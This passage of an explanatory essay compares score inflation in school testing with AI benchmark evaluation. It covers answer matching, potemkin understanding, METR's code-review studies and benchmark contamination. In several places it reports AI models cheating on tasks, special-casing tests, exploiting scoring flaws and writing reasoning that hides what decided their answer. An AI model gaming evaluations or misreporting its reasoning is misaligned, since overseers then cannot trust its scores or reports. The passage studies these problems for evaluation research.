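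Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The tested model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems that software can mark reliably, and measured agreement with the software on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model doing the matching. A much larger model that judged the answers without the reference scored 0.72. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because the tested model chose correct options for problems it could not solve without them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because the matcher graded the same written answers as the software, while the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt, and a model's success can vary between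 attempts.

Some models also ranked considerably lower on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when they had to write their answers. The students in Rodriguez's studies mostly ranked the same in both formats. The difference may be because developers optimise some models for conversation and others for benchmark scores, whereas students on the same course have had similar preparation. The model rankings cover fewer than half of the original questions, because each question had to make sense without its options and have one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague answer, and the method does not suit code, where many different programs can be correct.

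### Explaining a concept and using it

Removing the options prevents one kind of lucky answer, but a model could still produce right answers from a false rule. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that examinations work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that nobody with any of these misunderstandings can answer entirely correctly. If pupils only used the three methods of adding decimals described above, the single question .8 + .15 would be a keystone. It would not be a keystone for a model that used a fourth method, such as one that works for short numbers and fails for long ones. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding" when it answers the keystone correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

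Mancoridis and colleagues took correct definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use each concept they had defined correctly, by recognising examples, writing their own, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. They failed 40 per cent of the time at both writing and editing, and about 28 per cent of the time at recognising examples. The reported rate for recognising examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

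*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human comparison group, and that students memorise definitions they cannot apply. The post also halves all three failure rates, although the study had doubled only the recognition rate. The objection is still strong. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give the combinations of answers they found, but Benny came close to giving one. He knew that his height and his friend's, 157.5 and 145.5 centimetres, added up to 303.0, but his written rule gave 30.30. Without human results, the 40 per cent figures cannot show that models are worse than people at applying definitions, or different from them.

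Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the objection by making the keystone harder. When passing also required classifying several examples correctly, the models that passed did only slightly better on further examples. In another test, models wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the rates do not affect the argument about keystones, which is that an examination designed around human mistakes may miss mistakes that only models make.

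Models can also state a correct rule and then fail to apply it, whereas Benny faithfully applied a false one. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 explained correctly how to compare decimals and then said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. An evaluator who asked only for the rule would have found Benny's error but missed this one.

### Interviewing a model

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) automated the oral follow-up by having one model question another. The interviewer, GPT-4o, first rewrites a benchmark question so that the other model cannot simply recall a published answer. If the reply is wrong, the interviewer points out the error without revealing the solution and lets the model try again. It then asks a follow-up question, such as how the model worked out a particular quantity.

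When interviewed on 500 rewritten mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved 44 per cent at the first attempt and 64 per cent by the third. The later scores reflect how well a model uses feedback as well as its mathematical ability. The follow-up questions asked after correct answers are closer to Erlwanger's question. GPT-4o handled 99 per cent of them on the mathematics problems. On a different set of reasoning problems, the specialised mathematics model DeepSeek-Math handled only 42 per cent of the follow-ups to questions it had just answered correctly.

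That gap might mean that models give right answers without understanding, but it might also mean that a model trained to solve problems is bad at conversation. The interviewer was right only about 90 per cent of the time, and it adapted its questions to each reply, so different models got different questions. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using follow-ups to find out why a model fails, not to rank models. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 or earlier, but a stronger interviewer could follow the same procedure.

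### Code that works and code that people can use

A program repair can also produce right answers for the wrong reason. In the running example, the faulty function starts with zero as its "largest so far" and fails on lists of negative numbers. A model might replace the zero with −1000. The function then gives the correct answer for −4, −1, −9 and passes any test with ordinary numbers, but it returns −1000 for a list containing only −5000 and −2000. A programmer reading the repair would probably see the problem immediately.

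METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with this kind of reading. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts, four of which had passed, and judged that none could go into the project unchanged. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing the passing code would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the projects' own programmers had spent on the tasks.

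The sample was tiny, and METR's staff knew that they were reading a model's work. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with both problems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. They did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 per cent, for example, became 50. Even the adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the rates at which patches passed the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the passing patches.

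Some of those rejections were over untidy code or a project's conventions, which is weak evidence of whether the model understood the fault. In others, the patch did not fix the problem or broke something else. METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what models can do, since the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest one tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the gap has not obviously closed. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores code by whether maintainers would accept it. The best model on its hardest part, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent, according to Hyrax's company blog (2026).

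Concealing the author mattered because reviewers are harder on code when they know it came from AI. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), programmers rated their willingness to accept changes that had passed automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the change if it came from AI, and 21 were more willing. Even so, projects had merged 73.5 per cent of the AI refactorings studied in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026). Acceptance does not prove that code works, however. A reader can notice the −1000, but has to measure a program's speed to know whether it has improved. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted AI changes that were supposed to make software faster and found that nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

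### Written reasoning as shown working

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, much as a pupil shows working, and evaluators can often read it. The written reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had decided the answer.

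A model's reasoning can also be better than its answer. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed an essential element from definitions and asked models whether the result was correct. One altered definition left out the condition that a computer loads parts of a program into memory only when it needs them. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned this condition in its reasoning but then accepted the definition without it. A marker who gave credit for the reasoning would have correctly concluded that the model knew the term, but might have missed that it could not spot the error. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without written reasoning rejected.

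Written reasoning can still reveal things that answers alone do not. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. An admission in the reasoning is stronger evidence than a tidy derivation, because the model may have written the derivation to fit an answer it reached some other way. If a model writes that it is guessing, or that it will special-case the tests, an evaluator has good reason to discount the right answer that follows.

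Erlwanger had reason to believe Benny's explanations, though they were often odd, because Benny applied his rules consistently and they predicted his answers to new questions. That is better evidence than fluency. Evaluators can test a model's reasoning the same way. If a model's explanation is that its repaired function starts from the first number in the list, the repair should also work for −5000 and −2000.

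### Is correct behaviour all there is?

Perhaps none of this requires a notion of understanding. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to understand mathematics is to have mastered its moves in practice, and Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the only part of understanding worth caring about. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a machine that solves new problems by imitating the steps of human reasoning is reasoning. On this view, Benny's only trouble was that he got additions wrong, and a test with enough additions would have shown it.

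This seems right as a definition of competence. Every failure described above eventually leads to a wrong answer or unusable work, and a model that never failed anywhere in the domain would be competent, whatever method it used. But a test covers only part of the domain. If one list in 500 contains only numbers below −1000, the probability that 200 randomly chosen lists include none of these is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. The bad repair would then pass with full marks. Wrong answers can mislead too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who does not understand how a question is worded. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) accordingly presents its scores as evidence of performance and not of competence, despite its title.

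Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain why people look for understanding as well as success. Checking whether someone stays competent in unfamiliar conditions takes a lot of time and resources, so people rely on understanding as a quicker sign. A pilot or doctor who can explain the principles will probably cope with a case that nobody has seen them handle. On this account, understanding is evidence of competence that has not been tested.

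Explanations are weaker evidence of competence in models than in people. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that fluent explanations may mislead people who rely on them to judge competence, and the decimal and definition cases show how. Models are also much easier to test than pilots, so evaluators have less need to use explanations as a substitute for testing. A firm can have a model repair several thousand new programs and deliberately include strange inputs that a random sample would miss. Someone still has to think of those inputs, and asking why the function starts at −1000 is one way to find them.

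## What did teaching to the test do to school scores?

Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. The schools paid the contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

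The psychologist Donald Campbell used this case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) to illustrate what people now call Campbell's law. He argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it should track. For example, some American police departments were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed.

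Campbell admitted the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought achievement tests could still be useful where teachers aimed at general competence. Campbell's law predicts that teaching to the test will inflate scores, but not by how much. If a district's scores rise by ten points, we can't use the law to work out how many of those points reflect learning.

### Seven ways to raise a score

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, thinks the phrase "teaching to the test" covers too many different things to be useful. In *Measuring Up* (2008), he divides test preparation into seven types.

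| Response | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | A better curriculum | Raises competence and the score |
| Teaching more | Extra lessons | Raises both, up to a point |
| Working harder | More homework | Raises both, unless the load puts pupils off learning |
| Reallocation | More time on algebra, which the test favours, and less on geometry | Depends on how much the neglected topic matters |
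| Alignment | Matching lessons to the official standards behind the test | The same as reallocation |
| Coaching | Practice in eliminating wrong options | Usually raises only the score, or wastes time |
| Cheating | Giving pupils the answers | Raises only the score |

Koretz argues that aligning a test with official standards does not prevent misleading scores, although many officials think it does. The test still samples only some of the standards, and teachers can neglect the rest. Some coaching can make scores more accurate, though, such as a few minutes' practice for young children who have never filled in a machine-scored answer sheet.

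Reallocation and coaching make scores misleading in different ways. Koretz imagines an employer who estimates applicants' vocabulary by testing them on 40 words. Before the test, someone teaches the applicants those 40 words. They now know the words, and there is nothing wrong with the test, but the employer can no longer use their scores to judge how many other words they know. Reallocation has this effect on a larger scale. With coaching, a pupil who solves equations by eliminating answer options knows less than the score suggests even about the equations on the test.

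### Measuring inflation

Score inflation is a rise in scores larger than the rise in competence they are taken to show. Researchers estimate the rise in competence with an audit test, a second test of the same domain for which the pupils have not specifically prepared. The estimate is

inflation = gain on the pressured test − gain on the audit test

The two tests usually have different scales, so researchers express both gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. Suppose a district's average on the pressured test rises from 200 to 220. If the standard deviation is 50, the gain is 0.4 standard deviations. Over the same years, its average on the audit test rises from 60 to 62. If the standard deviation there is 20, the gain is 0.1. Inflation is the difference between the two gains, 0.3 standard deviations, which is three quarters of the gain the district announced.

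The subtraction can go wrong in both directions. If pupils try less hard on the audit test because it doesn't count, the estimate will be too high. If both tests are multiple choice, practice in eliminating options will raise both scores, and the estimate will be too low.

A strong correlation between the two tests cannot replace this comparison. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (2003), education researcher Lorrie Shepard points out that height and weight are also highly correlated, but nobody would measure people's height to find out whether they had gained weight.

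### Every state above average

John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that the state's pupils scored above the national average although the state did badly on most other measures of education. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) surveyed all 50 states and found none below the national norm in elementary school. Cannell obtained results for 3,503 districts, and 2,857 of them (82 per cent) were above average. Researchers named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town in a radio show where all the children are above average.

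The result is possible because the publisher of such a test gives it once to a national sample, and for years afterwards compares every pupil with that sample rather than with other current pupils. Education Week (1988) reported that a study by a southern education board had corroborated Cannell's findings, and that publishers said pupils had improved since the sample was tested. Cannell replied that states using three recently updated tests were already well above average in the first year, before pupils had time to improve. Cannell blamed samples that had included more weak pupils and had received no preparation, and schools that taught the same test questions year after year.

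When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old edition of its test with a newer one in 1986, elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. Scores may have fallen because the questions were less familiar, because the newer edition compared pupils with a more recent sample, or both. Cannell's survey cannot separate the two causes. Linn, Graue and Sanders compared trends in the scores reported by states and districts with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils, which has no consequences for their teachers. According to Shepard's *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* (1991), they found that the state and district scores were rising faster than the National Assessment scores.

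### A district takes its old test again

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) looked for score inflation by giving pupils unfamiliar tests. They studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district published each school's results on a commercial multiple-choice test, and had switched to a different one in 1987. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in randomly chosen classes at 36 schools.

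The table shows the median school's mathematics results as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of pupils seven months into third grade, which is when the district held its tests.

| Test and year | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986, its last year in use | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, 1990, without preparation | 3.83 |

In the district's published scores, mathematics seemed to dip when the test changed and then recover. But on the old test, the schools were now about four months behind their 1986 level. Koretz and colleagues could not attribute this decline to the schools' ethnic mix, which had hardly changed on average.

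About 750 of the pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, their median score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the current test and the 51st on the old one, after an adjustment to put both on norms from about the same year. The gap was equivalent to seven months of schooling.

This difference is between score levels rather than gains, because there was no uninflated starting score from which to measure gains. Schools had presumably prepared for the old test too while it counted. The comparison therefore assumes that an unprepared pupil would reach about the same percentile on both tests. That might be false if the tests covered different topics or if one publisher's national sample was weaker.

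A second audit test avoided both problems. Shepard and two colleagues wrote questions that matched the current test's content but not its format, including some that were open-ended and some that had more than one correct answer. Such questions are harder, so the researchers calibrated the new test against the current one in two other districts, one where testing had low stakes and one that used a different high-stakes test. A different group of pupils in the original district took the new test and scored 15 percentile points and seven months lower in mathematics than on the current test.

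The pupils might have done worse because the researchers' tests did not count. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving between 133 and 136 pupils in each subject a parallel form, a second version of the current test with different questions. If the pupils had stopped trying, their scores should have fallen, but the scores stayed within two percentile points and one month of the official results. Recent practice could have raised scores enough to hide a loss of effort, but the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly in all three subjects. The result also suggests that the pupils had not relied on memorised answers, which would not have helped with new questions. They had apparently learned to answer the kind of question that the current test contained.

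The findings for reading were weaker and inconsistent. On the specially written test, pupils scored seven percentile points, or three months, lower. The median pupil had the same grade equivalent on the old and current tests, though a slightly lower percentile on the old one. Yet reading scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, much as mathematics scores had. The gap may have been small partly because the median school's reading score on the current test had risen by only a month since 1987, leaving little gain to inflate.

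### How narrow practice works

In Shepard's 1991 survey, 68 per cent of teachers in high-stakes districts said they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the year. One third-grade test asked pupils to circle one-third of three ice cream cones, and the district's practice sheet had them circle one-third of three umbrellas. According to Shepard, many pupils who practise only this way cannot circle two-thirds of nine sticks. They may have learned only that the answer to a question about thirds is one object.

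To test this kind of learning directly, Marilyn Koczor taught some fourth graders only to turn Roman numerals into ordinary ones, and others only to do the reverse. Half of each group then took a test in the direction they had practised, and half in the other. Those tested in the other direction scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower. Because the pupils were assigned at random, the difference in practice probably caused the gap. But learning Roman numerals is a small task, so the result is weak evidence of how much a year of mixed teaching inflates scores.

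### Chicago and Texas

In 1996, Chicago began attaching serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice test. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score to move up. Schools where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. The economist Brian Jacob describes the results in *High Stakes in Chicago*.

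Jacob used records going back to 1990 to predict how pupils would have scored without the policy, given their backgrounds, earlier results and existing trends. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, which can raise scores on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, but Jacob calculated that guessing explained only a small part of the gain.

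Jacob used the Illinois state test as an audit test. Chicago pupils also took it, but it had no direct consequences for them. Over the 1990s as a whole, their scores rose about as much on the state test as on the Iowa test, which suggests little inflation. But in third and sixth grade, the improvement on the state test had begun before the policy and did not speed up afterwards. If the policy's effect is only the gain beyond the earlier trend, the policy raised Iowa scores but hardly raised state scores, which suggests that nearly all of that Iowa gain was inflation.

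Jacob accepts neither conclusion. The state test put more weight on problem-solving and less on computation than the Iowa test, and pupils may have tried less hard on it once only the Iowa test counted. Results for individual questions on the Iowa test are more informative. Pupils gained 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Teachers had probably shifted time towards the skills that counted most on the test. But the weakest schools also improved at problem-solving, so their pupils had learned more than arithmetic routines.

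Jacob also objects to Koretz's view that a gain on the tested sample matters only if it extends to the whole domain, arguing that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worthwhile. That is true, but a city that announces a rise in "mathematics" is claiming a broader gain, and the audit test checks that claim.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas's rapidly rising scores on its own test with its scores on the National Assessment. Texas fourth graders had improved more in mathematics on the National Assessment than pupils nationally, but less than they had on the state test. Another team at the same research institute, RAND, had praised the state's National Assessment gains, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents the two reports as seemingly contradictory. They are compatible if Texas pupils did learn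 more but the state test exaggerated how much. In Kentucky, where the state test included performance tasks, researchers also found larger gains on that test than on the National Assessment.

### Was it cheating?

Richard Phelps, a longstanding defender of standardised testing, thinks lax security and cheating inflated scores, not the high stakes that other researchers blamed. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he points out that nearly all the tests in Cannell's survey had no formal consequences for pupils or teachers. School districts bought, stored, gave and sometimes marked these tests themselves, and staff could read the questions in advance and allow extra time. Tests with formal consequences usually had much tighter security, so on Phelps's view high stakes may even reduce inflation by making officials guard the test. Cannell also moved towards this explanation. In a 1989 follow-up,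 which the Los Angeles Times reported, he accused educators of helping pupils cheat.

Phelps's own statistics give the theory little support. Phelps measured inflation as the distance of a state's scores above the national norm, adjusted for its results on the National Assessment. States with lax security averaged 10.6 points and those with tight security 8.9. But in an analysis that controlled for other factors in the 20 states with complete data, security had no significant effect (p = 0.61), and the estimate was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Phelps concedes that this is a poor test of the theory, because it included no direct measure of cheating and some states may have described the security of a different test.

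Low achievement on the National Assessment was the best predictor of score inflation in the analysis. Phelps suggests that low-achieving states inflated their scores to compensate. However, the inflation measure already subtracts the National Assessment result, so some of this relationship comes from how the measure is calculated.

Phelps's criticisms of the 1991 study are more serious. Koretz and colleagues never named the district or the tests, so nobody can repeat the work. They also did not say exactly what the stakes were, and they presented the work at a conference as preliminary findings. Phelps also asks why pupils should do equally well on two tests written by different companies, when curricula differ and change over four years. This is a good objection to the comparison with the old test, but a much weaker one to the comparison with the specially written test, which covered the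 same content as the current test.

Phelps argues that if the official test really had high stakes, pupils should have tried harder on it and scored higher than on the parallel form, and that otherwise the study provides no evidence about high stakes. But the pressure could have fallen on teachers, because the district published their schools' results, and the eight-year-olds could have tried about equally hard on both tests. The parallel form is also a problem for Phelps's own theory, since pupils who had seen the official questions or received help with them should have done worse on new ones.

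Phelps also cites studies of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Across 21 comparisons, Becker found that coaching raised scores by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. These figures are good evidence against the claims of commercial coaching companies, but they are less relevant to schools that rearrange a whole year's teaching around a test.

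### Real gains under pressure

Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement*, studied a federal law that required every state to test pupils annually and hold schools accountable for the results. The law changed less in states that already had such systems, so they used those states as a comparison group. They examined whether scores in the other states departed further from their earlier trends once the law took effect. They measured achievement with the National Assessment, which schools had little incentive to prepare pupils for, rather than the states' own tests.

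*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010) also reports that mathematics improved among younger pupils, particularly those from disadvantaged backgrounds, but it found no improvement in reading. The method assumes that the two groups of states had no other reason to diverge at that time, but it does not rely on scores from the high-stakes tests. Phelps adds that the economist John Bishop found higher achievement on tests without stakes in places that required pupils to pass a graduation examination, even among pupils several years from taking it.

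These results show that pressure can increase learning, not just inflate scores. They do not show that the states' own scores were accurate, because Dee and Jacob measured how much pupils had learned, not how much the states had reported. A state could improve by 0.1 standard deviations on the National Assessment and report a gain of 0.4 on its own test.

Cheating and outdated norms may account for much of what Cannell found, but they do not explain the 1991 mathematics results, where the parallel form and the specially written test point to narrow preparation. Those results come from one grade in one district, so the size of the gap cannot serve as a general correction. Later studies suggest that inflation varies with the subject, the test and the starting point. In Chicago, the same scores could imply that almost none or almost all of the gain was inflation, depending on how Jacob treated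 the earlier trend. An audit test is therefore most useful if it starts several years before the main test has consequences, so that there is a record of the trend before the pressure begins.

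## Are AI benchmark scores inflated in the same way?

AI developers have strong reasons to raise their benchmark scores, because customers and investors use these scores to compare models. Most of the methods that schools used have counterparts in AI development. Developers can choose training data that emphasizes the tested skills, matches the test's format or even contains the answers. They can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and a model can learn to score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring software instead of doing the task.

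### Shifting training towards the test

Developers choose the text that a language model learns from in pretraining, the first stage of its training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to use benchmarks to choose this text. The researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and used it to select about a tenth of the full collection. Other developers have used trial and error. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) notes that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared benchmark scores when they chose their mixtures of pretraining text.

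Koretz would call this reallocation, and its effect depends on what the developer neglects. If the 200 faulty programs in the running example are all in Python, the developer might add Python code to the training data and remove Java code. The score would rise, but the claim about small programs in general would become less true.

Some developers write practice tasks for their models. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that work by typing commands into a computer. The paper reports a check of these tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for copied passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. The benchmark items included those of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. Such a check can keep test items out of the training data, but the model still gets a lot of practice at the kind of task on the test.

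Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of newer models' apparent superiority came from such practice. They could not inspect most models' training data, so they gave every model the same preparation and compared them again.

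They began with 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They divided these at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report mixing instructions and question-answering material into pretraining. Since models trained with more computing power tend to score higher, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

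Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point below which models only guess. r is the score from guessing, and ε is random error. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was small and not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal, often from the level of guessing, while the newer ones had improved comparatively little.

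They then tried to recreate the gap. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When they fine-tuned both groups again, the difference disappeared.

A further experiment separated the effect of practice from that of leaked answers. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by calculating which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but a large lead appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. The newer models' lead on MMLU also vanished when the researchers stopped listing the options. Leaked answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have become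 better at multiple choice.

Format practice mattered far more here than in the studies of SAT coaching. Pupils already know how to choose from a list, but some of the older models could not do it at all, so their scores understated their knowledge. Some practice made the scores more accurate, as it does for young children who have never seen a machine-scored answer sheet. The trend was still misleading, because a reader who took MMLU as a test of knowledge would have concluded that newer models had more knowledge than older ones trained with the same computing power.

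The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the test format. A pupil who has had algebra lessons knows more algebra than a pupil who hasn't, even if the same lessons would close the gap. The experiment shows that the older models could catch up, but not that the newer models' 19-point lead was due to inflated scores.

Adjusting for preparation also cut the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth. This figure measures the gain in accuracy for a given amount of computing power. Total ability may have risen much more, since developers also used more computing power.

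This method needs suitable practice material, and the choice affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the material. They instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers to make similar answers more likely. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions repeatedly and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common answer to that question, so this stage needs no answer key.

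Wang and Heckel applied the procedure to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that developers had trained further in reasoning. In published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points, but the lead almost vanished after the procedure. The published scores came from several papers, so differences in testing conditions may explain part of the original gap. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead. This suggests that further training can add ability as well as familiarity.

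Practising on the test questions might itself have inflated the scores. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was nearly the same on each, so the models had not just learned answers to individual questions, although they may still have adapted to that benchmark's style of problem.

### Leaked questions

Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is like giving pupils the answers, but it can happen by accident when developers collect text from the internet. *BAITBENCH* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that filters for exact copies miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination themselves, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, report that most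 models have no public figures on how much of the test was in their training data.

An audit test can estimate the effect without access to that data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one of the first for language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style, number of steps and size of answers. Harder problems would also lower scores, so they checked in several ways whether the two sets were comparable. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Others solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K. Two models older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

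Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop, and even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, such as Phi-2, which lost 6 points but still solved more than half.

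GSM1k resembles the parallel form in the 1991 school study. Pupils did as well on that form as on the official test, even though narrow practice had apparently inflated their scores. A small gap on GSM1k is therefore good evidence that a model has not memorised answers, but practice with that type of problem could still have inflated its score.

Some later evidence of contamination comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that is close to the running example. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company would stop using it. OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared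 in about version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, while another model checked their replies for details that GPT-5 had not supplied. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in calling the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make competitors look better, but OpenAI reported the problem in its own model too. These results prove that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but do not show how many points of a model's score came from that exposure.

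OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Some of that rise is probably real and some may be inflation, but the pass rates alone don't show how much is real.

Rewording old questions is easier than writing new ones, but the results are harder to trust. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8 per cent of them online with their answers. They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions to describe key terms instead of naming them, and six models scored an average of 7 percentage points lower on the reworded versions. But the rewording may have made the questions harder or less clear, and GPT-4o's own score did not fall on the questions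 it had reworded. The average drop is also 7.0 points when calculated by model but 11.5 when calculated by subject, although both should summarise the same answers.

### An audit with garbled questions

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare the AI industry to a school system organised around exams. They argue that a benchmark score mixes the ability to pass tests with the ability to handle new problems, and propose an audit to show how much contamination has affected the score.

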